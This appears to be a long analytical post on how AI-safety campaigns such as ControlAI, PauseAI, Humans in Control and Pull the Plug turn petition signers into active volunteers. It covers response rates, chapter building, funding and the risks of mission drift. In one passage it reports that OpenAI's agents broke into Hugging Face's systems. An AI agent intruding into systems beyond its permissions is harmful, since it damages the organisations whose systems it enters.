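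thezvi quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to American voters rose as much in one week of September 2026 as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. A lawmaker who reads that poll could conclude that voters agree with the campaigners but won't punish her for doing nothing, though twenty letters from her own district would be some evidence that they might.

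### Emails spread too thinly

Both cases depend on the effect of 10,000 emails, which may have been small because ControlAI spread them across 650 constituencies. Each MP would have received an average of about 15 over many months, which an office that logs hundreds of messages a week would hardly notice.

ControlAI can't easily fix this by emailing everyone at once. Its 50,000 British subscribers average about 77 per constituency. At the typical 1.4% response rate, one appeal would bring each MP about one email. At the 3.5% that People's Vote achieved, it would bring fewer than three. For one MP to get 20 emails in the same week, around a quarter of ControlAI's subscribers in that constituency would need to write.

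A mass email can't achieve that, but a chapter might. If Ruth's chapter had 15 members and each wrote and asked one friend to do the same, the MP would get up to 30 letters. ControlAI could pick the 20 constituencies where it has the most active subscribers, set up chapters there first, and hold its appeals in each one until the MP has a decision to make.

ControlAI could also test whether letters help its advisers get meetings. It could randomly choose half of the 600 or so MPs who haven't signed and ask subscribers in those constituencies to write to their MP, requesting that they meet ControlAI. Two weeks later, its advisers would invite all 600 to a briefing, using the same words. If 10% of MPs normally accept, a test of this size would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 18%. The test would require little more than the invitations, and ControlAI could use it to estimate how many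 briefings the letters led to, which it can't do from its current figures.

If letters made no difference to who accepted a briefing, ControlAI would have a good reason to spend additional money on advisers. If letters nearly doubled the number of briefings, it would have little reason to choose between constituents and advisers, because each would make the other more useful.

### What other campaigns ask for after the first step

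The Center for AI Safety's tool also starts with a message to lawmakers, drafted around the issues each visitor chooses. The center's *Take Action on AI* page describes this as an easy two-step process. In November 2025 the center followed it by asking people to share the tool, and promised them updates on how to stay involved.

If the satisfaction account is right, it is better to ask people to share only after they have written. Choosing issues makes the email slightly more personal than a fixed text and tells the centre what each person cares about. The centre could use this in later requests, since someone who ticked a box about jobs might ignore an invitation to a talk on human extinction.

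Online video creators launched the Team Human petition on 3 October 2026. The Center for AI Safety, which supports it, puts the creators' combined audience at more than 300 million subscribers. Diario TI (2026) points out that this total counts some people more than once and that subscribing doesn't amount to signing the petition. The centre plans to deliver the signatures in Washington and Brussels during autumn 2026, but it announced no further request for the signers.

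If one subscription in a thousand led to a signature, the petition would have 300,000 names. At the typical response rate, emailing every signer the following week would produce about 4,200 messages to lawmakers. Waiting until after the petition was delivered would probably produce fewer.

Unlike most petition organizers, the creators can reach the same audience again without anyone's email address. A second video could show the signatures arriving in Washington and ask viewers to write to their own representative that day. The creators couldn't address signers separately, but signers who watched would see that their signatures had been delivered, which most petitions don't show.

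The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has been open for a year, but it is uncertain how many people have signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported 50,000 signers soon after the launch. Without citing a source, the volunteer's *Cheat Sheet* gives more than 136,000, nearly twice the number on the institute's site in July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute's natural way of reaching signers again is its monthly newsletter, which aims to keep readers "ready to take action". *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025) claimed over 65,000 subscribers. If PauseAI was right that the statement had 100,000 signatures that month, at least a third of the signers weren't getting the newsletter. The share was probably much larger, since the institute had plenty of subscribers before the statement. Signers who weren't subscribed may have agreed to other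 emails. If they didn't, the institute has their names but no way to ask them for anything.

MIRI has tried a conditional pledge, in which people promise to join a march if enough others promise too. This addresses the worry that one person's effort would be wasted, because nobody has to march alone. The pledge asks more of people than a petition does, but they don't have to act until later, and may never have to. The Hong Kong experiments suggest that many pledgers wouldn't turn up, and that a very large number of pledges could give some of them an excuse to stay at home.

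A pledge at least identifies people who say they would turn up somewhere in person. Without waiting for the total, MIRI could put pledgers who live near each other in touch and suggest that they meet, so that they would travel to any march with friends.

Organisations that mostly work on other issues have also begun asking people to act on superintelligence. On Resistbot, an American service for petitioning officials by text message, someone named Courtney started *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* on 10 September 2026. The petition had 645 signers at the time of the page's count. After people sign, Resistbot encourages them to promote the petition, share it and invite friends by text. These steps would bring in more signers without making existing signers more involved.

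Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* is a large environmental group's form letter to Congress supporting a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The group's supporters may be better at writing to Congress than new AI signers, because many have done it before. But most of them joined because of food, water and climate, and the group will soon be asking them about those issues again. An AI campaign would gain more in the long run if Food & Water Watch's confirmation page also invited people to a local meeting about AI, run by a group that would still be working on AI the following month.

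## PauseAI and other AI groups that build local chapters

Food & Water Watch could send its supporters to PauseAI, which already runs local meetings about AI. By October 2026 it had groups in 17 countries. PauseAI treats those groups as its main work, whereas ControlAI invites people to a chapter after they have written to a lawmaker. PauseAI has also published enough about how it takes on volunteers to show where newcomers are likely to get stuck.

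### From sign-up to a local group

According to PauseAI, when someone fills in the volunteer form on its website, the onboarding team gets an automatic message, and a team member invites the volunteer to a one-to-one call. On the call, the team member asks the volunteer to help an existing local group, start a new one, or join one of the international teams.

Starting a group is a lot to ask of someone who signed up last week, but asking fits the identification account because a few newcomers will be ready to do it.

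Ruth can also attend an online welcome call, which PauseAI wants its onboarding volunteers to host once a fortnight. If she signs up the day after one, she'll wait almost two weeks for the next. That could be too long, since most of the People's Vote supporters who wrote to their MP did so within three days. PauseAI partly deals with this by suggesting things people can do straight away, from five minutes of sharing posts to an hour of writing letters. Putting one of these in the first email would help.

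In a local group, an organiser should meet Ruth one-on-one early on. PauseAI's guide for local organisers recommends asking why she joined, explaining what the group is trying to do, and suggesting a role that suits her. She might plan events, contact local journalists, speak at other groups' meetings or organise letters to legislators. She should leave knowing what to do next. The whole group then meets weekly to monthly for about an hour, and each person says what they will do before the next meeting.

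Much of this resembles what Han's stronger chapters did, including the drinks and game nights. The guide also acknowledges that some groups will fizzle out. It tells organisers to give volunteers a say in plans, match people with tasks they enjoy, and recruit all year rather than only at the start.

New volunteers may still struggle with their first serious task. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalls spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. The email led to a meeting with a staffer, who said that frontier AI wasn't the MP's department and that no constituent had ever raised the subject. The co-founder left "confused and demoralised".

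PauseAI Australia now shares sample emails and compares the replies. An experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting, talk it over with them afterwards, or go in their place. One volunteer in Tasmania wrote a single letter, was offered a meeting, and asked a director of the group to take it. She had already acted as a constituent, and the chapter kept the meeting even though she was nervous. Going with the director would have done more to turn her into an activist, because she could then have led the next meeting herself.

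### How the German chapter starts a local group

Many groups give new local leaders a guide and leave them to work things out. PauseAI's German chapter sends somebody to help them, according to PauseAI Global's mid-2026 funding appeal (da Rui and Fournes).

The process starts when a volunteer offers to lead or the chapter finds a possible leader through AI safety and effective altruism groups. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) A volunteer who works full-time on local groups plans a first event with people in the city, then travels there to help them hand out flyers and advertise the event online.

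After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the other local groups, and the national chapter starts tracking its results. The national chapter offers topics and activities for meetings, but groups can try their own ideas, and the chapter copies the ones that work. The chapter also tries to make sure the group would continue if its leader left.

That last step matters because young groups sometimes ended when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away, according to PauseAI Global. The monthly call should help, since the national chapter would hear that a leader was struggling before the group stopped meeting.

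This is probably the most useful model for an AI group with signers in a city but no chapter. If its petition form had asked for postcodes, the group could email every signer in Leeds, for example, about a first event and send someone experienced to help run it. That person's time would limit how quickly new chapters could start. If each one took two weeks, a full-time volunteer could start about 25 a year, with no time left to help existing chapters.

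### Organisers who train organisers

PauseAI wants to overcome that limit through what it calls recursive organising, in which each organiser trains others, who then train more. A chapter leader's job is to teach people to do the work and help the best of them lead, rather than do it all herself. PauseAI Global credits the idea to older movements and names Ella Baker, who built parts of the American civil rights movement this way.

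The arithmetic is attractive. If 10 organisers each train one more every three months and nobody leaves, there will be 160 after a year. But the result depends heavily on how many leave:

organisers after n quarters = starting number × [(1 + r) × (1 − a)]ⁿ

Here r is the number of new organisers each organiser trains in a quarter, and a is the share who leave by the end of that quarter. If 30% leave each quarter, the 10 organisers become 38 after a year instead of 160. If half leave, there are still 10. If each organiser trains one person a year, losing 20% a quarter stops growth. A group therefore needs to know its attrition rate to tell whether recursive organising is working.

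PauseAI tries to speed this up with its PauseCon training events. About 80 people from 15 countries attended the Brussels event in February 2026. Within weeks, some attendees had founded PauseAI Belgium, others had run large AI safety events in Czechia, and PauseAI Germany had gained another full-time organiser. These are good signs, though self-selection could explain some of them.

Fast growth of this kind could leave PauseAI with dozens of groups that want different things. PauseAI addresses this risk with a federation charter dated 26 March (PauseAI Global, 2026). Under the charter, a local group is an informal gathering of volunteers in a city or country. It needs approval from the country's chapter leader or PauseAI's organising director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on the website. Only groups that have shown they can run long campaigns and maintain a core team are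 called chapters. Chapters get more support and carry more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

Chapters adopt PauseAI's mission, values, public positions and code of conduct, which they can add to but not contradict. They decide almost everything else. They use the name under a licence that PauseAI Global can withdraw, and they pass important press requests to its communications director.

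The charter gives Ruth plenty of freedom over how her group works. She can choose whether Leeds holds a talk or a bike ride and whether it approaches one MP or five, but she can't limit its campaigning to jobs. Volunteers who want a say in the basic demand may find that frustrating, while those who join because of the demand can trust that it will remain in place next year.

### What PauseAI had counted by mid-2026

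PauseAI Global reports that about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer by mid-2026. Newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in, although some chapters had room for more. A year earlier, *Overview AI Safety Outreach Grassroots Orgs* had described PauseAI as the best equipped of the groups it listed to absorb new members.

These applicants aren't typical petition signers, because they have already asked to help. PauseAI's first campaign to involve 12 national groups, before an AI summit in India, did produce thousands of petition signatures, along with thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries. PauseAI Global doesn't report how many of those signers later volunteered, or how many of the 200 monthly applicants got a call, did a first task or were still active six months later.

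PauseAI couldn't have reported much of this for earlier years, because its first real participation numbers came from Activoice, an email tool it introduced after a change of leadership in December 2025. Supporters can use the tool to send a representative a personalised email in under a minute, and each chapter chooses which politicians to target. PauseAI was also setting up a database to record its contact with people and their responses. If the database includes onboarding calls and local attendance lists, PauseAI should be able to follow someone from their first email to leading a group.

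The French chapter has the most visible results. It had more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff, and launched ten local groups in about six months. During a campaign about AI and jobs, it held demonstrations in three cities, recruited six partner organisations and sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers through Activoice.

Paying a membership fee is better evidence of commitment than signing a petition, and fees help a chapter survive when a big donor leaves. But there are still so few paying members that, even if they all belonged to the ten new groups, each group would have only about ten. France also had Fournes, who worked full-time and unpaid for two years, mostly on building the chapter. Few countries will find someone who can afford to do that.

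All this cost less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026. PauseAI Global said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned. At 200 applications a month, the survival budget comes to $125 per application. If one applicant in ten was still active after six months, each active volunteer would cost $1,250, less than half the $2,810 in the earlier example of a campaign that buys more signers. If only one in 50 was, each would cost $6,250. The budget also pays for conferences and international campaigns, so the cost of gaining a volunteer is lower than these figures. But PauseAI can't tell whether it is doing well without knowing what share of applicants stay active.

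The money was due to run out in October 2026. A reader of the appeal asked what PauseAI had told its chapter organisers, who might want to know if the central organisation would exist in six months. The question was fair because groups rely on PauseAI Global for the website, volunteer onboarding and small grants. The French chapter could probably carry on without that support, but a new group of five people might not.

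The British chapter had a similar problem sooner. It costs about £100,000 a year, and PauseAI Global could pay for it only until the end of June. Its director, Joseph Miller, had suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run the chapter and was still running it in October.

### 681 sign-ups in one week

PauseAI already had too few people to welcome volunteers when public alarm about AI rose sharply. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the story grew over the following weeks. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence.

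PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to an October article on Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine website. The article seems to be a repost from the *Guardian*, because *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, a Croatian report on Srednja.hr, attributes the same figures to that newspaper. The figures come from PauseAI itself, but the implied starting rate of about 50 a week fits its earlier account of 200 applications a month, or about 46 a week.

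PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of the 681 sign-ups, so some people may have signed up because of a protest they saw or attended. The timing still suggests that most signed up because of the news.

PauseAI asks its onboarding volunteers for two to five hours a week. If every newcomer gets a half-hour call, that is enough time for each volunteer to call four to ten newcomers a week.

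| Week | Sign-ups | Hours of calls | Callers giving 5 hours | Callers giving 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, mid-2026 | 46 | 23 | 5 | 12 |
| After the Hugging Face incident | 100 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| Coxon's warning | 681 | 340 | 68 | 170 |

The half-hour is an assumption and excludes the time spent arranging calls. National groups could share the work, and some people would never answer, but very few volunteer organisations could find 68 trained callers within a week.

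Suppose PauseAI had 20 callers who each gave an average of three and a half hours a week, enough for 140 calls. The last of the 681 would wait about a month for a call. If sign-ups then fell back to 100 a week, the queue would take more than three months to clear, and everyone who joined in the meantime would wait too.

Group calls would help. If a third of the 681 came to welcome meetings of about 30 people, two hosts could welcome them all in eight one-hour meetings. Calling only those 227 people individually afterwards would take about 114 hours. Including the hosts' 16 hours, the total of 130 hours would need between 26 and 65 volunteers, which is still difficult but no longer unrealistic. PauseAI would lose some shy people who might have enjoyed a private call but not a meeting with 30 strangers.

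A surge can also produce some of the callers it requires. Fournes says many volunteers suddenly decided to give far more of their time, and PauseAI could ask them to take calls for a month, using a one-page script. Someone who joined in June might do this better than a veteran because she remembers what confused her.

PauseAI can't measure until March 2027 how many of the 681 people who joined in September are still active after six months. People who join because of frightening news may stop taking part when the news changes, and most of them probably know nobody in the group. PauseAI Global cites research showing that people usually join movements through someone they trust.

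But a surge can be worthwhile even if most people leave. If 20% of the 46 people who sign up in a typical week stay, PauseAI gains about nine volunteers. If only 3% of the 681 who signed up during the surge stay, it gains about 20.

The shortage of callers also lets PauseAI test whether the calls work. If it can call only 200 of 681 people next time, it could choose them at random and invite the rest to a group meeting. After six months, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference as large as 12% active in one group and 5% in the other. The test is worth running because thank-you calls to donors had no effect in the large trial.

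### Other ways to give people responsibility

Four other campaigns with local volunteers rely less on a single onboarding call. Two use the PauseAI name, but they work differently.

PauseAI UK has built an online platform called Catalyse, where volunteers can join or start projects, take on tasks and record their progress. A project might be a local talk, research or a visit to an MP. Volunteers can search for work that suits their skills, location and free time. PauseAI Global is considering it for the whole federation. After a surge, a platform like this could give hundreds of people something to do before anyone is free to ring them. It probably suits confident people best, since people who aren't sure they have anything to offer may look through the list and leave.

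The British chapter is also unusually open about its size. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller's 2026 account, asked how many people were really involved. Miller replied that about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people would fairly reliably turn up when asked. If those 100 were spread evenly, which they surely aren't, there would be about one for every six or seven constituencies.

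The group is small, but Iqbal Mohamed, an MP who had used PauseAI's notes in a debate, proposed one of its amendments to a cybersecurity bill. Miller's answers also show that a campaign's summary of itself can be flattering. In his account, a film screening in Parliament helped to inform MPs and peers. When the reader asked how many came, he said he believed two MPs, one member of the House of Lords, and four or five staff had attended.

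PauseAI US relies more on individual local leaders. Besides the volunteer posts of five to ten hours a week, it offers a summer internship with similar responsibilities, regular workshops and an end date that fits the academic year. The end date is a good idea for the same reason that short chapter projects are. PauseAI US would need to ask the interns to do something specific in September, or it could train people who then leave.

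Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January 2026, wants AI safeguards to matter in the 2028 American presidential election. Jon Warnow, who co-founded the climate organization 350.org, took over in August. The group uses a "snowflake" model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead their own teams. A staff member who supports six leaders, each leading six other people, reaches 42 volunteers but has to keep in close touch with only the six leaders.

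Humans in Control (2026) is still mostly finding volunteers and forming teams, particularly in states that vote early in the presidential primaries. It says that running some presentations and teams has shown that people are willing to take part, but that it is too early to judge whether they will stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that can continue without close direction from staff. Other AI groups could adopt these measures, which are better than the number of sign-ups.

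The group has planned a day of action for 14 November 2026, when volunteers across the country will give a presentation on AI risks. Attendance will show how well it can mobilize people. To learn how well it can organize them, it should count how many hosts run a second event and how many audience members help run it.

Pull the Plug gets people acting faster than any of these. The British group launched publicly in January 2026 and has about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. It accepts direct action, such as disrupting events, which PauseAI rejects. The October article describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who signed up after growing increasingly alarmed about AI over the summer. She met three other members in a London bar, then went with them to a hotel where a senior executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak. Emma filmed while two of the others unfurled a banner and shouted.

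She had never done anything like it and was the most nervous of the four. Being in a small group probably made it easier, since two of the others had campaigned before and all of them would have noticed if she hadn't come. The experiment in Hong Kong also suggests that people are more likely to come back if they take part together. A PauseAI group could use the same format in a less confrontational way by sending four people, one of them experienced, to an MP's surgery.

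Pull the Plug uses similar methods for its larger events. Its *Let People Control AI* advertises a march planned for 5 December in London. Three days beforehand, the London group will make placards over a free meal. Pull the Plug encourages people elsewhere to book a bus with their friends. The registration form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, requires a postcode and lets people tick what they'd like to help with, such as outreach, art or planning, so the group can find potential organisers among those who register. Most AI petitions could add the same tick boxes at no cost.

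It is less suited to turning signers into constituents. An MP doesn't learn what her voters think from a disrupted dinner, and some people who would write a letter won't want to belong to a group that storms hotels. Fournes calls direct action of this kind "extremely counterproductive" because it lets AI companies portray campaigners as criminals.

### Is organizing too slow?

People who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years could reasonably object that there isn't time to train organisers, found chapters and wait for them to grow. Money might do more good if spent on briefings like ControlAI's, which gained signatures from politicians within months.

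PauseAI UK's figures partly support this objection. Miller describes one possible future with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, including 20 in every constituency, though that would take 13,000. The chapter's protests have doubled in size about every seven months. If volunteer numbers grew at the same rate, it would take more than five years to get from 20 regular helpers to 10,000, or almost four years starting from the 100 who turn up.

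Miller says nobody should treat the seven-month figure as precise. The latest data point is a march in London in February 2026, which drew about 300 people at its peak. PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, and each group brought about half the marchers. Counting only PauseAI's half, about 150 people, would remove one doubling, although Miller thinks that count is a little too low.

He estimates a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms the world if funding and staffing stay the same, and about 50% with ten staff. Anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at events, counts toward the 10,000. He was raising money when he made these guesses, but they still imply an 80% chance of failure on current funding.

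PauseAI replies that movements don't grow smoothly. An event can bring in huge numbers of people at once, but only a group that already exists can make use of them. Miller and his reader disagreed about how much this matters. The reader considered another future that Miller had described, in which an AI disaster leads to a march of a million people and the government agrees to negotiate a pause. He put the chance at roughly:

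0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5%

The three numbers are apparently the chances that protests keep growing, that a warning disaster occurs, and that the government responds. Miller objected that a government would be fairly likely to respond after a disaster, and he put the chance of the disaster at 0.3. If "fairly likely" means 0.5, the answer becomes 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about politics after a disaster, which data on volunteer calls can't settle.

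September 2026 was a small test of PauseAI's reply. In one week, the news brought in as many volunteers as PauseAI normally gets in more than three months. PauseAI could organise protests in three capitals that same week because it already had people there. This is decent evidence that existing groups can respond quickly, but not yet that they can keep the people who arrive. The shortage of callers suggests that PauseAI wasn't fully ready.

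Policies won quickly through insider work can also be reversed quickly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and parts of the European Union's AI Act among the successes of the insider approach. President Trump later cancelled the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its law. A larger constituency might have made both harder to undo, though the article doesn't show that it would have.

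The objection applies much more to leaders than to constituents. Ruth may take a year to become a good organiser, but she can write to her MP on the day she signs up. A group that expects to have little time could ask every newcomer for that letter first and invite them to a welcome call afterwards. It would benefit somewhat even from people who leave within a month, and still find its future organisers.

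### Could a larger movement lose its aim?

People join AI groups for many reasons, and as a group grows, its members may care less about extinction on average. In the comments on da Rui and Fournes's post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or complaints about AI. He sees a real danger that PauseAI could become simply an anti-AI group.

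The London march drew a similarly mixed crowd. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators who feared for their work, people worried about how much water data centres use, and a musician who wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. PauseAI Global says that at the assembly afterwards, people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". Some may well have done so, but an organiser is likely to remember the people who agreed better than those who didn't.

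PauseAI invites some of this itself by using worries about jobs to start conversations about larger risks, and Fournes welcomes data centres as a "concrete object of protest". Local issues attract people. In Scotland, where developers have planned at least 21 data centres, a rural conservation charity's list of supporters grew from 400 to 4,000. An AI chapter near one of those sites would have a local cause, which most AI chapters lack. But it might also attract many people who would be satisfied if the developer moved the data centre to another county.

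The Australian chapter lets people join for any reason but focuses its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. When someone raises data centres, it sticks to the facts and returns to the main subject. This works when trained volunteers speak for the chapter. It wouldn't work as well for letters, because a constituent who worries about her job will write about that, and the MP may reasonably respond with a retraining scheme. A chapter could ask each letter-writer to explain in her own words why she is worried, then end with the same request for a treaty.

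One commenter passed on a more political version of the objection, in which campaigners gather public anger about AI and more skilled politicians or companies then take control of it. AI companies might set up a sham regulator that bans everyone else's research and allows their own. The commenter cited the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the American government created to restrain the railways, but which the railways may have ended up using against competitors.

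PauseAI accepts that this could happen and hopes to prevent it by making one clear demand, getting policy experts to look for loopholes, and teaching members to expect such tricks. For example, one of its Australian directors recalls raising a volunteer's idea, guidelines for ethical investment in AI, at a meeting of national chapters. Within minutes, someone with experience of climate campaigns warned that companies could exploit the guidelines, as they had with green investment. Another commenter added that even regulation the companies had captured might slow the race more than no regulation.

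A single meeting does show why sharing decisions is useful, but it can't show that PauseAI would resist a well-funded company. A dozen chapters are more likely than a central office to include someone who remembers how companies misused green labels. Because chapters are open, though, a rival who wanted to redirect the movement could also join one.

The charter helps PauseAI Global protect its message by letting it stop a chapter from using the PauseAI name. But if 40 people in a chapter prefer to campaign against data centres, they can rename the group and carry on, and PauseAI will lose those volunteers. The licence also seems to have done little about PauseAI US, which still had the PauseAI name when PauseAI Global withdrew its endorsement. As one commenter pointed out, the public will judge each organisation by what the other does.

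A strict rule against illegal action can push people into a more extreme group. PauseAI told Transformer that Stop AI's founders started their own group because they wanted to take illegal direct action and PauseAI's leaders wouldn't allow it. The rule did protect PauseAI's reputation.

The worst way a movement could go wrong is by turning violent. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman quotes a critic who fears that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even if nobody tells them to be violent. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replies that it is easy but wrong to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force.

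In October Lubrano warned that more people could turn to violence if governments ignore demands for accountability over AI. PauseAI similarly justifies its existence by arguing that frightened people need something peaceful and useful to do. There is little direct evidence for either claim. But members of a local group see each other, so they can notice warning signs that people running a mailing list would not see. If somebody in Leeds started talking about hurting people, Ruth would probably hear about it, and she could refuse to work with him and call the police.
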